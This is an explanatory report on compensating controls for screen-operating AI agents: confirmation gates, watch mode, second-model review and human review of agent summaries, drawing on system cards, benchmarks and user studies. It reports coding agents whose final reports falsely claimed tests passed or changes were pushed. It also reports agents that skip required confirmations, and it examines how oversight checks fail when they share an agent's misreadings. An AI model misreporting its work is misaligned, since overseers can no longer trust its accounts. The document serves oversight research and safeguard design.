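# Compensating controls for AI agents that cannot reliably read the screen

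## How screen-operating agents misread, and what a compensating control must do

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen, as a person does. It receives pictures of the display and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Because it needs no special connection to the programs it works in, it can fill in a form on an old government portal or copy figures between two unconnected office systems. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial products with this ability, and OpenClaw is an open-source one.

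An agent that misreads the screen can press the wrong button and then record that it pressed the right one. Developers have put several safeguards around agents. A confirmation gate pauses the agent until a person approves an action. A preview shows the user, in words or a picture, what the agent intends to do before it acts. Restricted navigation uses software to limit which sites, applications or pages the agent can open. Whether these safeguards make up for unreliable perception depends on how the agent comes to misread the screen.

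### From screenshot to click

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to save an unfinished invoice as a draft. The harness, the software connecting the model to the computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a history of earlier steps. The model finds a button labelled "Save draft" and returns the command click(450,320), which means a click 450 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 320 from the top. The harness turns the command into a mouse event, and the operating system delivers that event to whatever is at that point. The harness then takes a new screenshot and the cycle repeats. Researchers use "grounding" to mean turning an intention, such as "save the draft", into a location on the screen.

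The command click(450,320) contains screen coordinates but no button name. In the screenshot the model received, those coordinates are the middle of "Save draft", and "Send to customer" is 40 pixels above it. If a 40-pixel banner loads at the top of the page while the model is computing its answer, both buttons move down and the same command emails an unfinished invoice to a customer. Someone who later finds the command in a log cannot tell which button the agent clicked without both the screenshot the model used and one from the moment of the click.

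*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source agent. When a user told it to send a greeting over WhatsApp, the agent minimised its main window and left a small transparent status panel on top of the desktop. It typed the message, but its click on the send button landed on its own panel. WhatsApp never sent the greeting, because nothing in the harness had checked which window would receive the click.

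Across 40 open-source agents, the same researchers confirmed 335 failures in which the agent's view of the task no longer matched the live interface. Of these, 88 began in the observation step, and 119 produced wrong behaviour without a crash or error to stop the run. The team first confirmed 99 defects and then looked for the same mistakes in the other agents, so the totals show how widespread the weaknesses are in the code, not how often a user would encounter one.

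### Kinds of misperception

Misperception, defined broadly enough to be useful for safeguards, is any difference between what the agent thinks the screen shows and what it actually shows when the agent's action takes effect. The agent could misperceive the bookkeeper's invoice in several ways.

| Kind | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Wrong element | The agent means to press "Save draft" and gives the coordinates of "Send to customer". |
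| Misread text | The agent reads a total of 7,300 as 1,300 and copies the wrong figure into the accounts. |
| Missed element | A warning that saving will overwrite an approved version is on the screen, and the agent carries on as if it were absent. |
| Outdated screen | The banner loads after the screenshot and moves the buttons. |
| Altered screen | Someone has changed the page on purpose so that "Send to customer" looks to the agent like "Save draft". |

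Small changes in the display can cause wrong-element errors. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested several open grounding models with the zoom reduced to 70%. The accuracy of one of them, GTA-1, fell from 92.8% to 89.2% on direct instructions, and from 65.8% to 57.8% on instructions that locate one element relative to another, such as "the box beside the customer's name". The paper's explanation is that the models had learned absolute positions at one scale, not how elements relate to each other. The leading commercial models ground far better than these, so the results are better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often they occur today.

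Other misreadings occur even when the agent's coordinates are correct. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that said an image was selected when the screenshot showed a selected text placeholder. If that agent then pressed Delete, it would remove the wrong object, and inspecting its clicks would not reveal why. *OSReward* (2026) counts missed loading indicators, missed error pop-ups, misread text and interface elements invented by the agent as perception errors.

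If the screen has changed since the screenshot was taken, the model may click the wrong thing even though it read the screenshot correctly. Deliberately altering the screen has the same immediate effect as an accidental misreading, but it is more likely to cause harm, because the attacker will aim for the most harmful click, while an accidental one may well hit something harmless.

A planning error is different from a misreading. The agent reads every word correctly but presses "Send to customer" because it has taken "finish the invoice" to mean sending it. *OSReward* makes much the same distinction, using "reasoning and planning" only for cases in which the agent perceives the screen correctly but forms a bad plan. It classifies wrong coordinates for a correctly chosen target separately, as action errors. For the bookkeeper, the difference between a misreading and an action error hardly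 matters, since in both cases the agent presses something other than what it meant to press.

A supervisor can catch a planning error by reading what the agent says it will do next, but can't catch a misperception that way. If the agent wrongly plans to send an invoice, it writes "I will now send the invoice", and the supervisor can object. If it mistakes the Send button for Save, it writes "I will now save the draft", and the supervisor has no reason to object because that is what the user asked for.

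### How good perception is in late 2026

The most direct tests of grounding give a model a screenshot and an instruction and check whether the point it returns falls on the right element. *ScreenSpot-Pro* does this with high-resolution screenshots of professional software. When it appeared in 2025, grounding models struggled with small targets and large screens. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 92.7% for that model without additional tools, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore missed about one target in fourteen, though on denser screens than an ordinary web form.

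Scores on tests of whole tasks have risen even faster. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) dates the first version of OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks, to April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from that year, completed 14.9% of them from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. The news site DevStyleR, citing OpenAI's figures, reported that GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on the revised OSWorld-Verified in late 2025 and that GPT-5.4 then scored 75.0%, just above the human reference of 72.4%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the leading system 90.2%, according to the official results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

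Scores fell again on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, consists of 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed 20.6% of the new tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. According to the research institute Epoch AI, full completion requires passing every checkpoint in a task, about 27 on average, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed.

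Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cites the 20.6% as evidence that agents cannot handle an interface as people can. Steelman Labs is developing its own approach to the problem, and the benchmark's creators draw a different conclusion from the same runs. They found that agents carried out local actions well but failed because they dropped constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification.

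The figure is also out of date. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists full completion rates of 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the latter on modified tasks and grading. On the offline part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives partial scores of 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The versions and settings differ too much for a precise trend, but scores have clearly risen. Even so, a high partial score doesn't show that any particular click will be correct. Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% when it fully completed 41.7% of tasks, and the checkpoint an agent fails may be the one that involves a transfer of money.

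Performance also varies by platform. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six platforms, giving them only screenshots. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. On Linux, three leading models beat the human rate, but the best results on iPhone and Mac software were 41.7% and 54.2%, both more than 25 points below it. A company that tests its agent on one system therefore learns relatively little about how it will perform on another.

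None of these task scores isolates misperception, and some successful runs hardly involve the screen. Steelman Labs points to an *OSWorld 2.0* run in which GPT-5.5 read a hotel site's source code, found the address to which the site sends reservations, and booked through it directly. A safeguard that monitors only clicks would not have detected this booking. Still, even a small error rate per action matters over a long task. If each action has a probability *p* of resting on a misreading, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWorld 2.0*. At one misreading per thousand actions, a task of that length has a 27% chance of containing at least one. Agents can repair some of their mistakes, but those in the *OSWorld 2.0* study spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing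 errors, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

### Why most failed runs have other causes

There is good evidence that agents fail more often through poor verification and planning than through poor perception. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 122 to be genuine agent failures and looked for the earliest mistake that caused each one. Verification and feedback accounted for 39.3% of these failures, planning for 35.2%, and execution and grounding together for 13.9%. Only nine runs failed through grounding itself, meaning wrong coordinates or the wrong control. In the largest group, 36 runs, the agent repeated an action without registering that it had changed nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No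 Results".

A control that compares each click with its intended target would do little to raise the completion rate. It would have caught the decisive error in at most nine of the 122 runs, and better planning or better checking of results would have rescued many more.

Misperception may not be rare, because the classification has no category for misread text or overlooked pop-ups, and such errors are counted under planning or verification. Dong and colleagues count plans built around nonexistent features as planning failures, while *HalluClear* (2026) treats an invented screen element as a perception failure. The agent that clicked 27 times had the words "No Results" in every screenshot. The labels are also uncertain, since the two AI models that first classified the runs agreed only moderately on causes, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

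The sample also provides little evidence about harm, because it contains only failed runs. It leaves out any run in which an agent pressed a wrong button and damaged something the scoring program did not inspect, but still passed. One click on "Send to customer" may lose the customer, which is worse than the few minutes wasted by 27 futile clicks. For the design of safeguards, the finding about verification is probably the most worrying part of the audit, because it undermines the easiest safeguard to add, which is having the agent check the result for mistakes.

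### What a compensating control has to do

If developers cannot yet make an agent's perception reliable enough for a task, they need another safeguard to make up for it. Security practitioners call this a compensating control. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow, permits one when a legitimate technical or business constraint prevents a business from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must serve the same intent as the original requirement, provide comparable protection, and be proportionate to the added risk. It must also go beyond what the standard already requires.

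For example, a shop might depend on a till whose maker no longer issues security updates. It could cut the till off from the rest of its network and monitor the little traffic that remains. The software is still vulnerable, but an intruder now has trouble reaching it.

For a computer-use agent, the unreliable safeguard is accurate perception, which is meant to ensure that each action does what the user wanted in the software. A substitute gives comparable protection if it stops harmful wrong actions about as often as accurate reading would. The proportionate level of protection depends on the task. An agent that pays suppliers needs much stronger protection than one that sorts holiday photographs, even if both misread at the same rate. Under the rule about going further, a bank's ordinary login page does not count as a compensating control, because an agent that is about to pay the wrong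 supplier can log in as easily as any other.

The isolated till is safer because the network barrier does not depend on the missing update. Many safeguards for agents lack that independence. For example, a confirmation gate may appear only when the agent recognises that it is about to send something to a customer. If the agent misreads "Send to customer" as "Save draft", it does not recognise that it is sending anything, so the gate never appears. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault causes the error and defeats the check on it.

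A check protects much less when it shares the agent's misreadings. Suppose an agent misreads one consequential button in 100, and a check misses one wrong click in 20. If the two faults are independent, an uncaught wrong click occurs once in 2,000 presses. Now suppose the check shares nine in ten of the agent's misreadings and misses all of those errors, but still misses only one in 20 of the rest. The rate becomes 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about one in 110, which is barely better than having no check. A developer who tested the same check on planning errors, with the screen read correctly, would see it catch 19 in 20 and might reasonably think it excellent.

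An independent check relies on something other than the agent's own reading of the screen. It might rely on the page structure (the machine-readable list of elements that many applications provide alongside what they display), a person looking at the live screen, or a rule in the invoicing software that blocks anything sent from the agent's account. Checks vary in how independent they are. A person who approves a step from the agent's written summary will not catch a mistake that the summary repeats, and a second model that receives the same blurred screenshot may misread the same small label. Page structure can also be incomplete or missing, which is partly why Shen and colleagues chose to test with screenshots.

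A safeguard's average success rate can mislead because it includes cases where the agent read the screen correctly. The test for a compensating control is whether it still works when the agent has misread the screen.

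## OpenAI's Operator: asking the user before consequential actions

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf to do things like order groceries, book restaurants and manage email. Its main protection against its own mistakes was a confirmation gate, which asked the user to approve consequential actions. OpenAI has published figures on that gate for Operator and several later models, so we can estimate how much harm it prevents and ask whether it still works when the agent has misread the screen.

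### A policy based on severity and reversibility

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, distinguishes tasks from actions. A task is what the user wants, such as a new pair of shoes. Actions are the steps towards it, such as searching, opening the checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do to the user or others, and by how easily someone could undo the result. A bad search wastes a few seconds, while buying the wrong pair costs the user money or at least means they have to return the shoes.

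OpenAI chose the safeguard based on the grade. It trained the model to stop and ask before the final step of risky actions, such as paying, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In one of the card's examples, Operator has drafted an email and asks whether to send it. In another, it has selected the emails under a Gmail label and asks whether to delete them. The safeguard therefore depends on the model's trained behaviour, and the browser does not itself block unapproved payments.

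OpenAI considered some tasks too risky even if Operator asked the user first, so it trained the model to refuse banking transactions, stock trades and certain high-stakes decisions. In a test on synthetic examples, the model refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused. On sites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email services, OpenAI added watch mode, which pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. It also blocked some websites to prevent illicit activity. These blocks don't protect against wrong clicks on permitted sites, though limiting the agent to a much shorter list of sites could reduce that risk.

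These safeguards depend to different degrees on how accurately the agent reads the screen. The model usually refuses a task because of the user's typed request, so misreading a button hardly affects refusals. Watch mode depends on which site is open. The confirmation gate depends on the model recognising, from the screen, that its next click will have consequences.

### Five serious errors in 100 tasks

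Before adding the safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases, it wrongly removed email labels in bulk.
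- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

OpenAI does not say how many of these errors began with Operator misreading the screen. For instance, the wrong date could have come from a misread calendar or a misunderstood instruction.

According to OpenAI, its safeguards against such mistakes, primarily confirmations, reduced the risk by about 90%. If that reduction applies to the serious errors, their rate falls from five in 100 tasks to about one in 200. Someone who gave the agent ten tasks every working day would then have a serious error about once every four weeks.

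That estimate is very rough because it rests on five errors in 100 trials, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at about 2% to 11%. Even if the 90% reduction is right, the remaining rate could be anywhere from one task in 500 to one in 90. The prompts were also OpenAI's guess at what people would ask for, made before the public had used the product.

The 90% is harder to interpret than the baseline because OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the figure. It cannot be a simple recount of serious errors on the same 100 prompts, because 90% of five is 4.5. One clue comes from a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, in which Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it (its confirmation recall).

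A gate prevents an error only if the agent asks before acting and the user notices that something is wrong. If the agent asks before a share *a* of its wrong actions, and the user catches a share *d* of those, the gate prevents *a* × *d* of the errors. With *a* at 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors put to them to achieve a 90% reduction. If they caught only half, the reduction would be 46%, and 2.7 tasks in 100 would still end in a serious error. Refusals and watch mode may account for part of the 90%, in which case users could catch slightly fewer. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that people are this attentive, particularly after they have approved dozens of correct actions.

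### Confirmation recall from 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its newer o3 model that May, it reran the same test and measured a recall of 94%. The new version asked before every financial transaction in the set. ChatGPT agent followed in July, combining Operator's browser with research and programming tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an overall recall of 91.0% and calls that an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the evaluation. Among the most critical actions, recall was 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% for high-stakes communications.

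OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and, four months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) report results from it under three headings, one of them a general category.

| Model | Date | Overall (2025) or general (2026) | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
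| o3 Operator | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Differences of a point or two between models mean little. The ChatGPT agent card gives 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version, both slightly below the figures in those systems' own cards. The 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol may be a similar fluctuation, but taken literally it means the model completed one financial transaction in 50 without asking.

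The broader figure stayed between 91% and 94% for a year and a half, while agents became far better at operating computers. Operator's underlying model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, less than half what the leading systems now score on the revised version. The tests of confirmation changed over the period, and people may disagree about whether some borderline actions need approval, which would keep any model below 100%. Even so, better perception is unlikely to close the gap by itself.

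Until March 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 instead to follow written policies that arrive with its instructions. One is OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions, and the other is a policy that an application's developer can adjust. OpenAI can now correct the rules without retraining the model. It did so in September, after testers found weaknesses in how dots, its always-on agents, asked for confirmation. The revised policy fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including one in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

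Developers can also use a written policy to make the gate less dependent on perception. A rule such as "ask before sending anything to a customer" works only if the model recognises the Send button. With "ask before every click in the billing program", the model needs to recognise only which program is open, but the user gets many more questions, nearly all of them about harmless clicks. With either rule, the model still decides whether the rule applies.

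OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how the confirmation policy affects the rate of results the user had not authorised, such as purchases or disclosures of data. OpenAI gave its models deliberately difficult tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of unauthorised results from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rates were already lower and fell less, from 3.4% to 3.0% overall and from 6.8% to 4.3% for transactions.

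The tasks were adversarial, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the comparison between the models is more useful. Without the policy, Astra made far fewer mistakes than Sol, and the policy removed only about an eighth of them, compared with more than half of Sol's. One possible explanation is that a better model already avoids the actions it recognises as risky, so most of its remaining errors are ones it does not recognise. A safeguard that the model itself triggers would be weakest against those errors. OpenAI does not report what caused them, so this explanation is a guess.

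OpenAI has also added Auto-review, a check that does not rely on the acting model deciding to ask the user. A second model examines certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI reported that, on an internal test of computer-use safety, Auto-review reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Whether it would catch a misread button depends on whether the second model sees the screen or only the agent's stated intention. When OpenAI tested Auto-review for dots, it edited records of the agents' work so that an action was no longer permitted, for example by deleting the user's permission from an earlier message. This tests whether the second model understands what the user has authorised, but not whether it would notice that the agent had misread the screen.

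### The case for asking the user

A good reason to ask the user before a consequential action is that the user knows what they wanted, while the agent has only the instruction they typed. If a bookkeeper wanted a draft and the agent asks "Shall I send this invoice?", the bookkeeper can say no without working out whether the agent misunderstood the request, misread an earlier page or followed malicious text hidden in one.

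A question at the end of a task can also catch misreadings from much earlier. Suppose the agent misreads a size label and puts the wrong shoes in the basket. Twenty steps later, it reaches the shop's checkout page, which lists the item, size and price, and asks the user before paying. The user can then catch the mistake without having supervised those 20 steps, by reading the page instead of relying on the agent's summary. The size on the page comes from the shop's own records, so the agent's misreading has not affected it.

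The argument is strongest for purchases. A checkout page shows card details, a total and a prominent button, so an agent would have to misread much of it to miss that it was about to spend money. Recall of 98% to 100% on financial transactions is consistent with this.

Asking the user first would probably have prevented two of the five serious errors in OpenAI's baseline test quite easily, because the wrong recipient appears in the email's address field and the wrong dish appears in the order. It is less certain that the user would notice the wrong date in the medication reminder, because they have to remember the right date while looking at a plausible wrong one. The bulk removal of labels is harder still to catch, because the user may have to look through a long list of emails to find the ones the agent should not have selected. Few people will do that when they have delegated the job to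 avoid looking through their email.

### When the agent does not know it should ask

That argument assumes that the agent asks. If the agent mistakes "Send to customer" for "Save draft", it will not ask, and the bookkeeper cannot notice the error from the missing question, because an agent that really is saving a draft does not ask either.

Published recall figures do not measure how often this happens. OpenAI built its original 607 tasks around categories of risky action, so they presumably involve actions such as buying, sending and deleting. "Save this invoice as a draft" requires no confirmation and would probably not be in such a set, but a misread button can do damage in that kind of task. OpenAI also does not separate the cases in which the model read the screen correctly from those in which it misread it.

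An average can hide a low rate of asking when the model misreads a button. Suppose the model misreads the decisive button in 5% of the test tasks, and asks the user in 30% of those cases and 95% of the rest. Its overall recall is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 92%, the same as Operator's, but it asks only 30% of the time when it is about to press the wrong button. These rates are invented, and the true rate for misread buttons could be higher or lower. A developer could measure the true rate by swapping or obscuring the labels on consequential buttons in a test application and counting how often the agent still asks.

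OpenAI knew the agent might fail to ask for confirmation. When it offered Operator's model to outside developers in March 2025, it had testers look for missed confirmations. It concluded that the safeguards helped but mistakes were still possible, and recommended human oversight outside the browser, where the model was less reliable. Four months later, OpenAI listed an agent that "fails to get user confirmation when it should" among the risks of ChatGPT agent. It gave the confirmations themselves and watch mode as the remedies.

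Watch mode is the more promising of the two against a misread button, because it does not require the agent to recognise the button. In ChatGPT agent, it switches on when the agent enters a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stays on for the rest of the task. The bookkeeper's invoicing site may not count as sensitive. While watch mode is on, the user is supposed to be watching if the agent moves towards the wrong button, but the mode ensures only that the user is present and active, and they may still be distracted. Even an attentive user may not see a wrong click until it has taken effect, since the agent does not pause before each action. OpenAI has published no figures on how many errors users stop in this way.

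Users who have to watch an agent also lose much of the benefit of delegating to it, and watching works poorly for the newest products. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, works on recurring jobs, and follows up with its user by text message, email or Slack. Users won't watch an agent that works through the night. If a dot asks for approval by text message, the user sees the agent's description of the page and has to find the page to check that description.

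### When the question repeats the misreading

The agent may also correctly ask the user to confirm a risky action but include its own mistake in the question. OpenAI found errors that make this likely when it tested whether Operator could acquire money and computing power on its own. The tests required Operator to copy long strings of characters, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses and API keys (the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to online services). Although it could have used copy and paste, Operator almost always read the string from the screenshot and retyped it, and it made mistakes. It had similar trouble with DNA sequences. In ten attempts to report the first 60 letters of an Ebola virus genome, it found the right page every time but never gave the right answer, because it misread or miscounted the letters.

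Suppose a user asks such an agent to pay a freelancer whose invoice gives a Bitcoin address. The agent misreads one character, types the address into the payment form, and asks, "I'm ready to send the payment to this address. Should I proceed?" The gate has worked as designed, and this would count as a success in a test of confirmation recall. But the agent has put the same wrong address in both the question and the payment form, so a careful user who compares the two will find that they match.

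This differs from the wrong-shoes case, where the checkout page showed what the shop was really about to sell. A live page is an independent check on information from the site, but not on information the agent entered. To find the error, the user has to compare the address on the page with the one on the freelancer's invoice, character by character.

In this case, other software would probably catch the error. Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum, extra characters calculated from the rest, and wallet programs use it to reject nearly all mistyped addresses. A mistyped API key usually fails to work. Dates and amounts of money have no such protection. If the agent reads 7,300 as 1,300 and asks whether to pay 1,300, the form will accept the figure, and it will look reasonable to anyone without the invoice open.

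Current models read screens much better than Operator did, so they should make fewer of these mistakes. Making the agent copy and paste selectable text instead of retyping it also prevents wrong characters, though the agent may still copy the wrong string, such as the address from last month's invoice. If a figure is in a scanned invoice with no selectable text, the user has to open the scan and check it.

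## The Magentic-UI studies: whether people catch errors in what an agent shows them

Confirmation gates rely on people noticing a problem with an action before they approve it. OpenAI has not published how often Operator's users notice such problems. The closest evidence comes from Microsoft Research, which built an agent for people to supervise and tested how well they supervised it.

### What Magentic-UI shows its user

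Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype that Microsoft released in May 2025. It browses the web, runs code and handles files. The left half of its interface shows the task, the plan and a running log of the agent's actions as text. The right half shows the browser the agent controls, which the user can watch live or review later as a series of screenshots.

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a lead model first writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, and the agent does nothing until the user accepts them. As the agent works, the log groups its actions under each step and folds them into a summary when the step is complete. The browser view animates each action just before it takes effect. The user can pause the agent or take over the mouse at any point. At the end, the agent writes a final answer.

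To determine when the agent needs approval, the developers labelled every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because a button can do almost anything, so a second language model decides whether to ask. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can also require approval for every action. With that setting, the system asks for approval even if the agent has mistaken "Send to customer" for "Save draft", but the user still has to notice that it is the wrong button.

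The plan won't help users notice an error, because the agent writes it before seeing the page, and the log contains only the agent's own account of what it did. The animated browser view is more useful, since the pointer moves to the button the agent is actually clicking, and an attentive user could see it heading for "Send to customer". But eight of the 12 people in Microsoft's first study wanted to do something else while the agent ran, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

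### The missing item in the basket

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents. In the first study, they used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once:

- adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online basket
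- saving every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a spreadsheet
- working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium

Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants working with the agent got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right total. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent did not scroll through a section of appetisers whose heading was already visible.

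These are failures of the person and the agent combined, so they do not show how many errors people caught and corrected. Most came from guessing or an incomplete search. The one failed pizza order is the closest to a misread screen.

In that attempt, the participant had decided to add garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the basket. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two. The researchers do not explain why. The agent's click may have missed its target, or the site may have failed to register it.

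An approval request would not have helped, because the participant wanted all three items and would have approved each one. The participant probably thought such requests unnecessary anyway. Mozannar and colleagues describe a user study that contains the same quotations under the same participant numbers. In it, this participant and five others considered approval unnecessary for adding items to a basket because the risk was low. That was reasonable, because a missing side dish is a small loss. The same mistake would be more serious if the log listed three suppliers as paid and the bank had paid only two.

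The participant could easily have found the error by inspecting the basket in the live browser, which was next to the log. But a plain sentence in the log already seemed to answer the question.

### Evidence from the agent and evidence from the application

The agent writes the log, so anything it has misread goes into the log too, but the restaurant's website produces the basket from its own records, regardless of what the agent has misread. The same distinction applies to everything a reviewer might check after the agent presses "Send to customer" by mistake instead of saving a draft.

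| Evidence | Source | What the bookkeeper would find |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Agent, before acting | "Save the invoice as a draft" |
| Log entry or final summary | Agent, after acting | "I saved the invoice as a draft" |
| Record of commands | Harness | click(450,320), with no button name |
| Screenshot at the moment of the click | Display | The "Send to customer" button at those coordinates |
| Invoice status and sent messages | Invoicing software | "Sent", with the time and the customer's address |

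Evidence from programming suggests that agents' own reports are a poor record of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the commands the harness had recorded in 5,851 real sessions. The average report mentioned about one action in 11. A summary can reasonably be brief, but some reports also made claims that the record did not support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" in a session in which it had run no tests. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the record contained no such command.

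The researchers could not estimate how common such claims are, because the judgments of the model they used to check them agreed poorly with a human reader's. They found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had actually done. If screen-operating agents do the same, the report after a wrong click will be especially reassuring, because it will describe the click the user asked for.

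A programmer can expose a false report by reading the record of commands, which lists the tests and files. For a computer-use agent, the equivalent record is a list of coordinates, so the reviewer also needs to see what was on the screen. But Magentic-UI takes screenshots at intervals, and while preparing their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to replace any taken before the page had finished loading.

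### Three ways to summarise the agent's work

Participants in the first study found the log long and repetitive. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had the same complaint about other agents. They said they skipped the reasoning an agent displays, or gave up on reading it, because it took too much time or attention.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter summaries for their second study. The Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation design is a short written justification with links to screenshots. The Specification is a checklist of requirements the answer must meet, followed by the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests to the museum. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. They could still open the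 full log.

| Design | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The Specification did best, but the percentages in the first column correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own tasks, so the Specification may have had easier ones.

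Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." This suggests that people may also miss errors caused by a misread screen, because a misreading leaves the process looking sensible. For example, opening the invoice, checking the total and saving a draft are the right steps, even if the agent actually pressed the wrong button.

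The checklist is also less independent than it looks, because its ticks reflect the agent's own judgment of its work. The researchers made all the summaries by hand, but they followed the agent's log even where it was wrong, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met appeared as met on the checklist. This was realistic, since software that builds a checklist from the log would make the same mistake.

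### Faster review, but no more errors found

In the third study, the researchers built the Specification into Magentic-UI's log and linked every requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could look things up on the web.

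| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* puts differences in seconds, percentages and ratings on one scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. The result is then reduced slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For time, the difference of 41 seconds and the standard deviation of about 62 seconds give −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means people took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

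With 12 participants, the confidence intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have helped people find errors faster. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and only just. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats answers as independent even though the same people gave several of them. The increase in false confidence is a reason for concern, but a larger study might not find it.

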